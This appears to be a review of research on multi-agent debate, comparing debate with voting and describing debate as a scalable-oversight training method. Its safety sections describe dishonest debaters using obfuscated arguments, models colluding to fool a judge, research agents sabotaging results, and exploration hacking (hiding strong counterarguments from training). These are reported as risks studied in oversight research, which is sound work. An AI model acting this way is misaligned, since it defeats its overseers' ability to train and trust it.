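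The Qwen agents showed a similar pattern on arithmetic when every agent saw every answer. Their average accuracy was 48.8% after both two and three exchanges, while the accuracy of their vote fell from 76% to 67%. On GSM8K, their average accuracy changed by less than a percentage point between two and five exchanges, while the vote's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 83.3%. Anyone who claims that debate leaves accuracy unchanged should therefore specify whether they mean the agents' average accuracy or the accuracy of their vote.

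### What debate would gain by keeping right answers

Choi and colleagues estimated how much debate loses when agents abandon right answers by running a version in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. They call this the oracle version because it requires knowing the right answers in advance. With Qwen agents that each saw every answer over five exchanges, ordinary debate averaged 70.8% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the vote on the first answers and 82.9% for the oracle version. On formal logic, the oracle version raised accuracy from 50.0% to 68.3%.

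The 12-point gap between ordinary debate and the oracle version is the most that better judgment could add in this setup. It probably overstates the loss from poor judgment, because the oracle also preserves lucky guesses. An agent that guesses at random on a two-option question will soon guess correctly, and the oracle then stops it from guessing again.

Choi and colleagues write that the oracle version always beat the vote, but in their arithmetic results the oracle scored 94% and the vote 99%. The oracle version can do worse when two of five agents are right and the other three each give a different wrong answer. The right answer wins the first vote by two to one, but if the three mistaken agents then agree on one wrong answer, they outvote the two that were right.

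They also tried two versions that don't need an answer key. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous majority. In the other, an agent adopts the previous majority answer 30% of the time and otherwise writes a new one. After five exchanges, these averaged 75.2% and 75.8%, well above ordinary debate, but neither matched the plain vote in any layout or at any length. Both work by making agents less likely to abandon the majority answer during the debate, and voting before the debate starts preserves that answer with less computation.

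### Earlier and wider comparisons

Huang and colleagues had already found that a nine-answer vote beat a nine-answer debate on GSM8K by about five points. They used all 1,319 test questions instead of the 100 in the original experiment, so their margins of error are much smaller. The vote's lead is nearly four times the combined standard error. With six answers each, the vote also beat a debate of one exchange, by 85.3% to 83.2%. A single answer scored 76.7%. They concluded that debate is better understood as a way to make several answers consistent than as a way to correct them.

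Their other experiments, in which models reviewed their own answers and tried again, suggest why correction is difficult. After two reviews, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of 200 questions. When the experimenters used the answer key to stop the reviews as soon as an answer was right, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3%. As in the oracle version of debate, the models often produced the right answer at some point but couldn't reliably recognize it.

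*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared three debate methods with several alternatives on seven sets of multiple-choice questions, using GPT-3.5. The debate methods were the original procedure from Du and colleagues, the format from Liang and colleagues, which has a judge and an agent that contradicts, and ChatEval, in which agents can speak in turn or all at once. The alternatives included a single agent, self-consistency, and Medprompt, which shows the model worked examples, shuffles the answer options and combines several attempts.

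Smit and colleagues tried many settings for each method and reported the best. Even so, a debate method scored highest outright on only one of the seven datasets, which involved tracking the state of a chess game, and it led by one point. Another debate method tied with self-consistency on a set of 50 trick questions. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, Medprompt scored 65%, the original debate procedure 64%, self-consistency 60% and the judged format 58%. When the researchers instead chose each method's settings on other datasets, most debate methods did worse than a single agent on the non-medical questions.

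Zhang and colleagues ran the widest of these comparisons. They tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks of knowledge, math and programming with four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each debate used about six model calls, and the baseline was a single call with an instruction to think step by step. For each of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, they used a statistical test to decide whether debate beat, tied or lost to the baseline.

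| Debate method | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original procedure (Du and colleagues) | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Judged format (Liang and colleagues) | 0 | 8 | 28 |
| Exchange-of-Thought, with personas and confidence scores | 2 | 13 | 21 |
| ChatEval, with agents speaking in turn | 4 | 22 | 10 |
| AgentVerse, with recruited experts and an evaluator | 5 | 14 | 17 |

No method won more than five of its 36 comparisons, even against a baseline that used far less compute. One of the clearest wins was AgentVerse's on HumanEval, a programming test, where it scored 85.6% to the baseline's 78.1% when both used GPT-4o-mini. But AgentVerse also runs the program it has written and gives the result to its evaluator, so the gain can't all be attributed to debate.

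Self-consistency did better than the step-by-step baseline in most cases where a vote was possible, and it made better use of extra tokens than the debates. Varying the number of rounds from two to four, or the number of agents from three to nine, rarely changed the outcome. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many wrong answers each method corrected and how many right answers it changed to wrong ones. ChatEval, AgentVerse and the judged format did a lot of both, while the original procedure and Exchange-of-Thought did less of both.

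### Whether tuning or stronger models change the result

Defenders of debate can reply that these experiments tested poorly designed debates. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, supports part of this reply. It found that researchers have mostly settled on one design without systematically comparing it with the alternatives. In that design, every agent sees every answer word for word, and a vote decides the final answer.

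Smit and colleagues changed the results of debate by telling agents, "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time", and varying X. On 376 medical questions, this improved the judged format by about 15% and the original procedure by about 5%. With X set at 90, the judged format went from the worst method on MedQA to the best. The setting also worked with GPT-4 but carried over poorly to Mixtral, an open model. On the trick questions, the agents did better when they disagreed.

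This shows that debate is sensitive to its settings, but it is weaker evidence that arguing helps. The 376 questions came from MedQA, so the researchers tuned the method on part of the benchmark they then used to test it. And the improvement came from telling an agent to agree nine times out of ten, even though its role was to object, so the method may have improved mainly because the agents debated less.

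Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler change, which was to tell the debating agents to think step by step. Their single-agent baseline already included this instruction, but the original debate procedure did not. Adding it raised debate's score on MMLU with GPT-4o-mini from 74.7% to 84.1%, compared with 80.7% for the baseline, and debate then beat the baseline on eight of the nine benchmarks. Many of the losses in the table may therefore reflect the missing instruction. Self-consistency still scored higher than debate on five of the seven benchmarks where a vote was possible. The researchers also improved debate by mixing different models.

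Other researchers attribute debate's failures to the agents' goals. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that agents competing to win have reason to mislead, while agents seeking consensus drop useful disagreements too early. They propose a collaborative format that rewards informative and truthful messages, and report that it beats earlier debate formats on tasks such as finding errors. That result doesn't establish whether the format also beats a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

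Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, accept that ordinary debate behaves like a martingale and try to change the conditions behind this. They sample extra first answers and start the debate from the most varied set. They also train agents to report their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to consider their peers' confidence. They report that these methods consistently beat both ordinary debate and voting on six question-answering benchmarks.

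The proof that variety helps assumes that debates with more distinct first answers succeed at least as often as debates with fewer. This may be false when the majority is already right. If ten attempts produce answer A six times, B twice, and C and D once each, a group of five chosen for variety would contain A only once or twice, losing the information about how often each answer appeared that a vote would have used.

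Training agents to use confidence avoids this problem, because a right answer given confidently can outweigh several given with doubt. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) similarly trains agents so that their private assessment of the discussion favors the truth. In both cases, the training could also make the agents better at answering alone. Zhu and colleagues, for example, directly reward correct answers. A fair test therefore compares the debate with a vote among the same trained agents.

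The evidence on stronger models is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found no gain from exchanges with Qwen2.5-3B, as expected from the martingale model, but a lasting gain with the newer Qwen3-4B. They also compared four agents after three exchanges with a vote among 20 answers, which they treat as the same budget. Debate scored 74.8% and the vote 71.6% with Qwen3-4B, and 60.1% and 58.2% with OLMo-3-7B. Most of the Qwen lead comes from one set of 60 morality questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8.

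Choi and colleagues saw no such gain with their larger models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on GSM8K with voting and at most 94.0% with debate, and the two methods tied on HellaSwag. With three copies of GPT-4, debate beat voting by 0.7 points on commonsense questions, tied with it on HellaSwag, and did worse on arithmetic and HH-RLHF.

Debate struggles to improve on a good vote partly because the vote leaves few errors to correct and many right answers that debate could change to wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues express debate's gain over the vote as the errors it corrects minus the right answers it makes wrong. Suppose the first vote is right on 80% of questions, and on another 10% at least one agent has the right answer but is outvoted. If debate makes one in twenty of the majority's right answers wrong, accuracy falls by four percentage points. To break even, debate would have to recover four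 in ten of the outvoted right answers, or find right answers that no agent gave at first.

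## The view that debate is for the judge

Comparing debate with a vote makes most sense when every agent is trying to give the right answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a different problem. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding answers that people approve of, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, a system may learn to give answers that merely look right. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, which is how a weaker supervisor can reliably supervise a more capable AI system.

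The proposal was to train two AI systems to win debates against each other before a human judge who is less capable than either. On this view, debate succeeds if the judge reaches the right verdict and the systems learn that honesty wins, even if the debaters learn nothing from each other.

### The game and the bet behind it

Two agents see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The agent who the judge decides said the most useful true thing wins, and the other loses.

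Suppose the question is where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Each statement adds a fact that could reverse the judge's verdict. If Alice had switched to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Agents in peer debate, however, are supposed to change their answers.

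A debate follows only one line of argument, although the full case for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and replies. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't judge an expert's move but can count the score after two strong players finish the game, and that score is evidence of whether the move was good.

The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, a liar will usually lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and training agents to win should make them honest. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting. It could fail, for example, because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Training would then reward the agent that argued for what the judge already believed.

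"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, two debaters saw the whole image and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the dishonest debater did not have to commit to a particular digit. The test favored debate because a debater could choose misleading pixels but could not invent them.

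### Why it is a training method

Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters by self-play, in which a model competes against itself and training rewards the winning side. The Go program AlphaZero learned this way. As one side gets better at finding flaws, the other has to produce answers with fewer of them. To save human time, a model trained to predict human verdicts could judge most of the debates.

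Once training is over, the system can answer questions without debating. Brown-Cohen and Kenton take this approach in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, keeping only the first debater's opening answer. The extra computation for debate therefore happens during training, whereas peer debate needs it for every question a user asks.

The method also needs both sides to try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, and so suggest starting debate training before a model is likely to collude.

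### How a weak judge can settle hard questions

To study how much a judge could gain from debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program limited to polynomial time, meaning its running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power and assumed perfect play.

Without any help, this judge can settle only the questions it can solve itself, a class known as P. If Alice offers a solution for the judge to check, the class grows to NP. A completed sudoku, for instance, is much easier to check than to find. If Bob can reply, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a statement by Alice that survives every possible reply by Bob?" Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every":

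there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that the judge accepts

Each addition lets the judge settle problems one level higher in a hierarchy of problem classes. Most computer scientists believe that every level contains problems the level below does not, although nobody has proved it. If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

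For example, suppose a calculation starts with a four-digit number and has 1,024 steps. Each step multiplies the number by 7, adds 3, and keeps the last four digits. The judge can check one step by hand but doesn't have time to check them all. Alice announces a final number, and Bob says it is wrong. An exchange is one statement by Alice, who gives the number halfway through the disputed stretch, and one reply by Bob, who says which half contains the error. Suppose Alice's calculation first goes wrong at step 700.

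| Exchange | Alice gives the number after step | Bob disputes steps | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 513–1,024 | 512 |
| 2 | 768 | 513–768 | 256 |
| 3 | 640 | 641–768 | 128 |
| 4 | 704 | 641–704 | 64 |
| 5 | 672 | 673–704 | 32 |
| 6 | 688 | 689–704 | 16 |
| 7 | 696 | 697–704 | 8 |
| 8 | 700 | 697–700 | 4 |
| 9 | 698 | 699–700 | 2 |
| 10 | 699 | 700 | 1 |

Alice has now said that the number was 4,218 after step 699 and 9,530 after step 700. The judge works out 4,218 × 7 + 3 = 29,529, keeps the last four digits, 9,529, and rules for Bob.

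Alice can't avoid being caught by lying about the midpoints. The disputed stretch always begins with a number both sides accept and ends with one that is wrong, so at least one of its halves must do the same. If her final number were right, she could give the true midpoint each time and win at the last step. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one exchange, so twenty exchanges are enough for more than a million steps.

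In this theory, more rounds let the judge settle harder questions, which is the opposite of what usually happens in peer debate. In the math experiments by Du and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues, accuracy leveled off or fell as debates grew longer. These results are compatible with the theory because halving leaves the judge less to check after every exchange, whereas peer debate gives the agents more to read and more chances to adopt a mistake. The theorem also assumes perfect debaters, so it doesn't imply that a tenth exchange between real language models would help a real judge.

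Debate can also save the judge's time without extra rounds. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyze a version in which Alice writes down the results of all the steps at once and Bob points to one that is wrong. For a calculation made of 1,024 elementary logical operations, the judge reads ten bits to learn where Bob is pointing and three more to check that operation. Again assuming all-powerful debaters, they prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

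### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Halving works only if Bob can tell which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles, mostly on physics questions. In *Debate update* (2020), they reported that a dishonest debater could often keep the judge from telling which half was wrong by building a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

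Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but no one knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, and splits this into the claims that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to know which.

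Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge, because the judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than checking the test. The physics arguments worried them more because honest ones were also long and fragile. They had written out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already contained around 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between about 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim for the honest side to win.

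They also describe a general method for making a dishonest argument. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has a collection of false claims from which almost anything follows.

Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks one step at random finds nothing wrong 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for a sound argument. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have a 50% chance of finding the flaw. The honest debater can say only that there is an error somewhere, which a dishonest debater would also say about a sound argument.

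Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it fails only when many steps are wrong. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind. An expert's confidence, for instance, may come from long experience that no chain of simple steps can reproduce. Their finding makes the PSPACE theorem a poor guide to what real debaters can do, though it doesn't refute the theorem, since a debater with unlimited computing power could always find the flaw.

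### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to make sure honest debaters can always find the flaw. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out all her reasoning in steps simple enough for a person to check. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side needs only a little more computation than the task itself, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Halving also works here, because both debaters can run the whole calculation.

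The protocol can handle questions on which people disagree. For example, Alice might be reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leave out a study because of a serious flaw. She must then say how likely a person is to agree with her, perhaps 75%. If Bob challenges that figure, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

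Small errors in these estimates can still add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume a limit, K, on how sensitive the conclusion is. If no judgment's probability changes by more than ε, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kε. The number of human judgments needed grows with K², so for an argument of 10,000 steps, K must be well below 100 for debate to save any human effort.

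The greater limitation is that Alice has to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own computation is short. The original proposal was powerful because debaters could explore one branch of a huge argument without writing down the others. Doubly-efficient debate gives up that advantage to avoid obfuscation.

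### Betting on where the error is

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to keep the advantage by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she was wrong, and the amount depends on the size of the error.

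In a simplified debate with one level, Alice's conclusion depends on ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the other, so she earns nothing on average. If all ten claims are true and Bob still says 90%, she gains 0.1 every time. A prover with an honest argument therefore gains slightly, while one with an obfuscated argument gains nothing on average.

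But with 1,000 claims, Bob could cast doubt on a true conclusion by giving each claim a 99.9% chance of being true, and Alice would gain only 0.001 by correcting him. The protocol therefore requires stable arguments, in which a doubt of ε about each claim creates a doubt of at most ρε about the conclusion, for some modest number ρ. If ten claims must all be true, ρ is 10. If the conclusion is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is only 4. Bob would have to give each favorable study a 25% chance of being wrong to overturn that majority for certain, and Alice could gain from correcting such a large mistake.

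The method still protects the judge when an argument is unstable, because the prover fails to win with it, but it also rejects some true conclusions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where a single error invalidates the whole argument, and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They also assume that an honest prover can answer every claim in its own argument.

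Stability also matters for training. Suppose every claim splits into four, over five levels. If an opponent chose branches at random, exposing one hidden flaw would take on the order of 4⁵ = 1,024 debates. With ρ = 2, prover-estimator debate would give a useful training signal after roughly 2⁵ = 32 debates. But the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims at each split. That factor is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten, so each split has to be small.

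A 2026 correction fixed an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. Even the corrected proof shows only that a good enough estimator exists. The procedure for constructing the estimator requires knowing the right answers, so developers can't use that procedure to train one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same stable problems, with guarantees that hold in the worst case instead of on average.

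A similar condition might make the second debater unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two equally capable models, one of them truthful. They show that a judge can verify some calculations with a single untrusted system by checking a sample of the human judgments involved. This works if the result would not change if a small fraction of those judgments were wrong. If their method also works for arguments in ordinary language, an opponent would be most useful for fragile arguments, where one wrong step changes the conclusion. Prover-estimator debate rejects those, and doubly-efficient debate can handle them only when Alice can write them out in full.

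### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

A theorem that honesty wins under perfect play doesn't show that training will produce honest players. For a similar reason, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should center on learning. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator, starting with two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on passages several thousand words long. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human who judges the final claim.

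Guan and Hou trained the estimator for up to 100 steps to match its probabilities to those judgments. After every fifth step, they updated the prover, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers. Neither made lasting progress. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without an upward trend, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did not learn reliably either, and the largest took four days to train for 120 steps.

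A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter version suggests one reason. The prover's smaller claims were barely related to the claim they were supposed to support, so settling them gave little evidence about the answer. The estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though the passage was in its prompt.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way language models learn, and say it is not merely a matter of scale. Their experiment doesn't establish this. The prover received at most 20 updates in 100 steps and ended up behaving almost exactly like the starting model, so we can't tell from it where the incentives would eventually lead. They also used small models and shallow debates, and did not test obfuscated arguments. The result is better evidence that the protocol is hard to get working than that it rewards the wrong behavior.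 Brown-Cohen and Kenton had more success with a simpler format in which one model criticizes another's solution to a math problem.

### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by producing false results. The agent works in an isolated data center for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then the developers reset the data center. The argument depends on four claims.

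| Claim | What developers would still have to show |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | The agent did not avoid winning strategies, and ordinary training can find near-optimal play |
| An agent that plays well gives correct answers nearly all the time | Obfuscated arguments lose, relevant questions have stable arguments, and human judgments are reliable |
| The agent stays about as accurate in use | Continued training on debates corrects any drift quickly enough |
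| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | Serious sabotage would take more bad actions than the error rate allows |

The main threat to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might keep a strong counterargument hidden from people by never using it. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out, and they call it a major gap.

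For the fourth claim, suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and 1% of them are wrong, an average of 20 bad actions. If sabotage needed 100 well-chosen bad actions, a single run would be very unlikely to contain that many, even if every error did as much harm as possible. Errors from different runs must not add up, so the developers reset the data center. The calculation doesn't help where one bad action could be disastrous, so Buhl and colleagues exclude such settings from their case.

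*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases of this type for departing from practice in industries that run safety-critical machinery. Engineers there use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have mostly used one to justify a system after building it. The criticism applies only partly to the debate proposal, which covers how developers train the agent and has them continue training it while it is in use.

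Buhl and colleagues describe the argument as "not strong with current techniques". They expect reliable human judgment to be one of the hardest parts to achieve. Random mistakes should largely cancel out during training, but a debater could learn to exploit a bias that most judges share. Developers could look for such biases by checking human verdicts on math problems against known answers, but judges who do well on those problems may still be unreliable on questions without known answers.

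## How accuracy changes with the number of rounds

Papers on peer debate often report that accuracy levels off after three or four rounds. The apparent size of the early gain depends on the baseline. In the school-math experiments by Huang and colleagues, three agents scored 6.5 points above a single answer after one exchange, but only 0.7 points above a vote among three independent answers. A second exchange changed little. To measure what debate rounds add, we should therefore compare the accuracy of the majority answer after each round with that of the first vote.

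Unreadable answers can also distort the start of the curve. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), Batra, Thukral and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, running each debate among three copies of the same model. Answers that their program could not read were most common before the first exchange. Scoring those as wrong understates the accuracy of the first vote and so exaggerates the gain from debate. With replies limited to 512 tokens, the limit Choi and colleagues used, Qwen3.5-9B ran out of space before its final answer in 28–50% of cases.

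Batra and colleagues raised the token limit to 2,048 and compared only questions on which every first and last answer was readable. After three exchanges, debate was 1.2 points more accurate than the first vote for two of the models. For the third, Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was 0.5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

### M3MAD-Bench

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared debate methods on nine models and 13 datasets covering knowledge, math, medicine, science and complex reasoning. Seven datasets contain only text, and six combine text with images. The team sampled 500 questions from each dataset.

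The experiments compared three kinds of debate: the original procedure from Du and colleagues, the format from Liang and colleagues in which one agent has to contradict another, and DMAD, in which each agent reasons by a different method (for example, one works step by step while another writes a program). The table gives average accuracy on the text datasets.

| Model | Single answer (%) | Vote among five (%) | Original debate (%) | DMAD (%) | Contradicting agent (%) |
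|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 59.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 55.4 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 64.8 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 64.9 | 60.1 |

The original debate beat the vote for four of the five models, but by no more than 1.3 points. Each average has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, and the debate generated at least six answers, while the vote used five. The other two formats scored lower than a single answer every time.

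On the image datasets, the original debate scored about two to five points higher than the vote, partly because of prompting. On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.4% when it answered directly but 26.0% when asked to reason step by step. The vote, which samples several such chains of reasoning, scored 27.0%. The debate scored 42.6%, still below answering directly. This dataset accounts for about three-quarters of the debate's average lead over the vote for that model.

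Li and colleagues varied the number of rounds for only two of the benchmark's combinations of model and dataset: Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVista, a set of math questions about images. Accuracy stayed flat or fluctuated, and on MATH it fell slightly after the first few rounds. They concluded that extra rounds offer little benefit, which fits the data, but results from two models can't establish this for all nine in the benchmark.

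Adding agents to the original procedure looked more useful. Going from two agents to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on MATH and from 66.6% to 70.2% on MathVista. But four agents did no better than two on MATH, and five did slightly worse than two on MathVista. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the overall gains are only a little larger than the combined standard error of the two scores. The six-agent debate on MATH also did no better than a vote among five independent answers, which scored 56.8%. The extra agents may have helped mainly by supplying more answers to count.

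### What researchers mean by a plateau

"Plateau" can describe several different curves. In one, accuracy rises over several rounds and then stays level. Du and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5 on arithmetic. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, saw it on graduate-level science questions, using teams of one stronger and two weaker models. The ten-exchange debates by Hu and colleagues mostly fit this pattern too, since stopping them early lowered accuracy by about one point at most.

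*Learning from Self-Debate* describes a common pattern in which accuracy improves early, peaks quickly and sometimes falls later. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), for example, agents debated whether documents were relevant to a search. When 651 debates that had reached agreement in the first round continued to a fifth, the share of wrong agreements was lowest in round two, at 3.9%, and rose to 5.1% by round five.

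If both figures are shares of all 651 cases, they differ by about eight cases. The sample also makes a decline more likely, because it excludes debates in which the agents had not yet agreed and further discussion could still resolve their differences.

In two studies, accuracy tended to fall as the number of rounds increased, without a clear early peak. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) found this with Llama 3 on yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found it with Qwen3-8B on questions about whether a law supports a conclusion.

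Elsewhere, nearly all of the gain comes from the first exchange, as in the school-math debates by Huang and colleagues.

The largest gain was in *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), where agents turned written planning problems into mathematical models that a computer can optimize. One round of debate raised accuracy on a benchmark of complex problems from 54.1% to 79.3%. Later rounds added little on most benchmarks, although accuracy on a harder set of industrial problems rose from 71.0% to 74.0% by the third round.

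Some results fit none of these curves. In the math experiments by Choi and colleagues, the vote before any exchange was usually the most accurate, so debate usually brought no gain. By contrast, *The Value of Variance* (2026) reports that five agents built on different models were still improving at ten rounds. Ordinary debate gained about 2–3% for every five additional rounds.

The table below gives debate lengths in exchanges where the procedure lets us convert from rounds. It keeps a paper's own round count where the numbering is unclear or where agents speak in turn, because later speakers in the first round have already read what the earlier ones wrote.

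| Study | Agents and task | Length tested | Best length | Beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 3 GPT-3.5, arithmetic | past 4 rounds | 3 or 4 exchanges | flat |
| Huang and colleagues | 3 GPT-3.5, school math | 1–2 exchanges | 1 exchange | flat |
| Choi and colleagues | 5 Qwen2.5-7B, math | 2, 3 and 5 exchanges | first vote | decline |
| Hu and colleagues | 7 agents, mostly judging responses | up to 10 exchanges | varied; rule stopped at 2–8 | about one point at most |
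| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | several rounds | first few rounds | slight decline |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MathVista | several rounds | no clear peak | flat or fluctuating |
| Xu and colleagues | 3 of mixed strength, science | past 4 rounds | about 4 rounds | little change |
| Kaesberg and colleagues | 3 Llama 3, yes-or-no reasoning | 1–10 rounds | no clear peak | slight decline, then a jump at 10 |
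| Nguyen and colleagues | 2–5 Qwen3-8B, law | 1–5 rounds | short debates | decline |

| *Completing Missing Annotation* | search relevance | up to 5 rounds | 2 rounds | more wrong agreement |
| *From Soliloquy to Agora* | optimization problems | 0–3 exchanges | 1 on most, 3 on a harder set | mostly flat |
| *The Value of Variance* | 5 different models | 3, 5 and 10 rounds | 10 rounds | not tested |

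The type of task doesn't determine how accuracy changes with the number of rounds. Across studies of math problems alone, accuracy has risen over several rounds, risen for only one exchange, or fallen from the first vote. Those studies also differ in their models, prompts and answer limits, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

Training can also change how much agents depend on debate rounds. *MADA-RL* (2026) describes small models trained to debate as proposers and critics. Across ten training runs, removing the debate rounds caused a large and statistically significant drop in accuracy. This is good evidence that the rounds help agents trained to use them, but it doesn't show how many rounds those agents need.

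### Where the figure of three or four comes from

Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, collected results on debate length from papers published between 2023 and early 2025. Tillmann's accounts of Du and colleagues and of Kaesberg and colleagues match what those papers report. The other peaks that Tillmann lists range from two rounds to five:

- In *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Peer Review Collaboration*, accuracy rose until the second round and then fell.
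- In *ReConcile*, gains leveled off around the third round. In *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, accuracy rose until the third and then fluctuated.
- In *GroupDebate* and *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, accuracy peaked around the fourth round and then declined slightly.
- In *Multi-Agent Sampling*, gains leveled off after five rounds, but the method searches a tree of possible responses instead of running an ordinary debate.

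Tillmann concludes that going past the best number of rounds usually lowers accuracy. That seems too strong for the studies in this list, since accuracy stayed level or fluctuated in about as many of them as it declined. On average, accuracy peaked at about three or four rounds, but the papers may number their rounds differently, which could shift any peak by one.

Tillmann also notes that many studies report results only up to three or four rounds. If accuracy is still rising at the last round tested, that round will have the highest accuracy in the results, even if a longer debate would do better.

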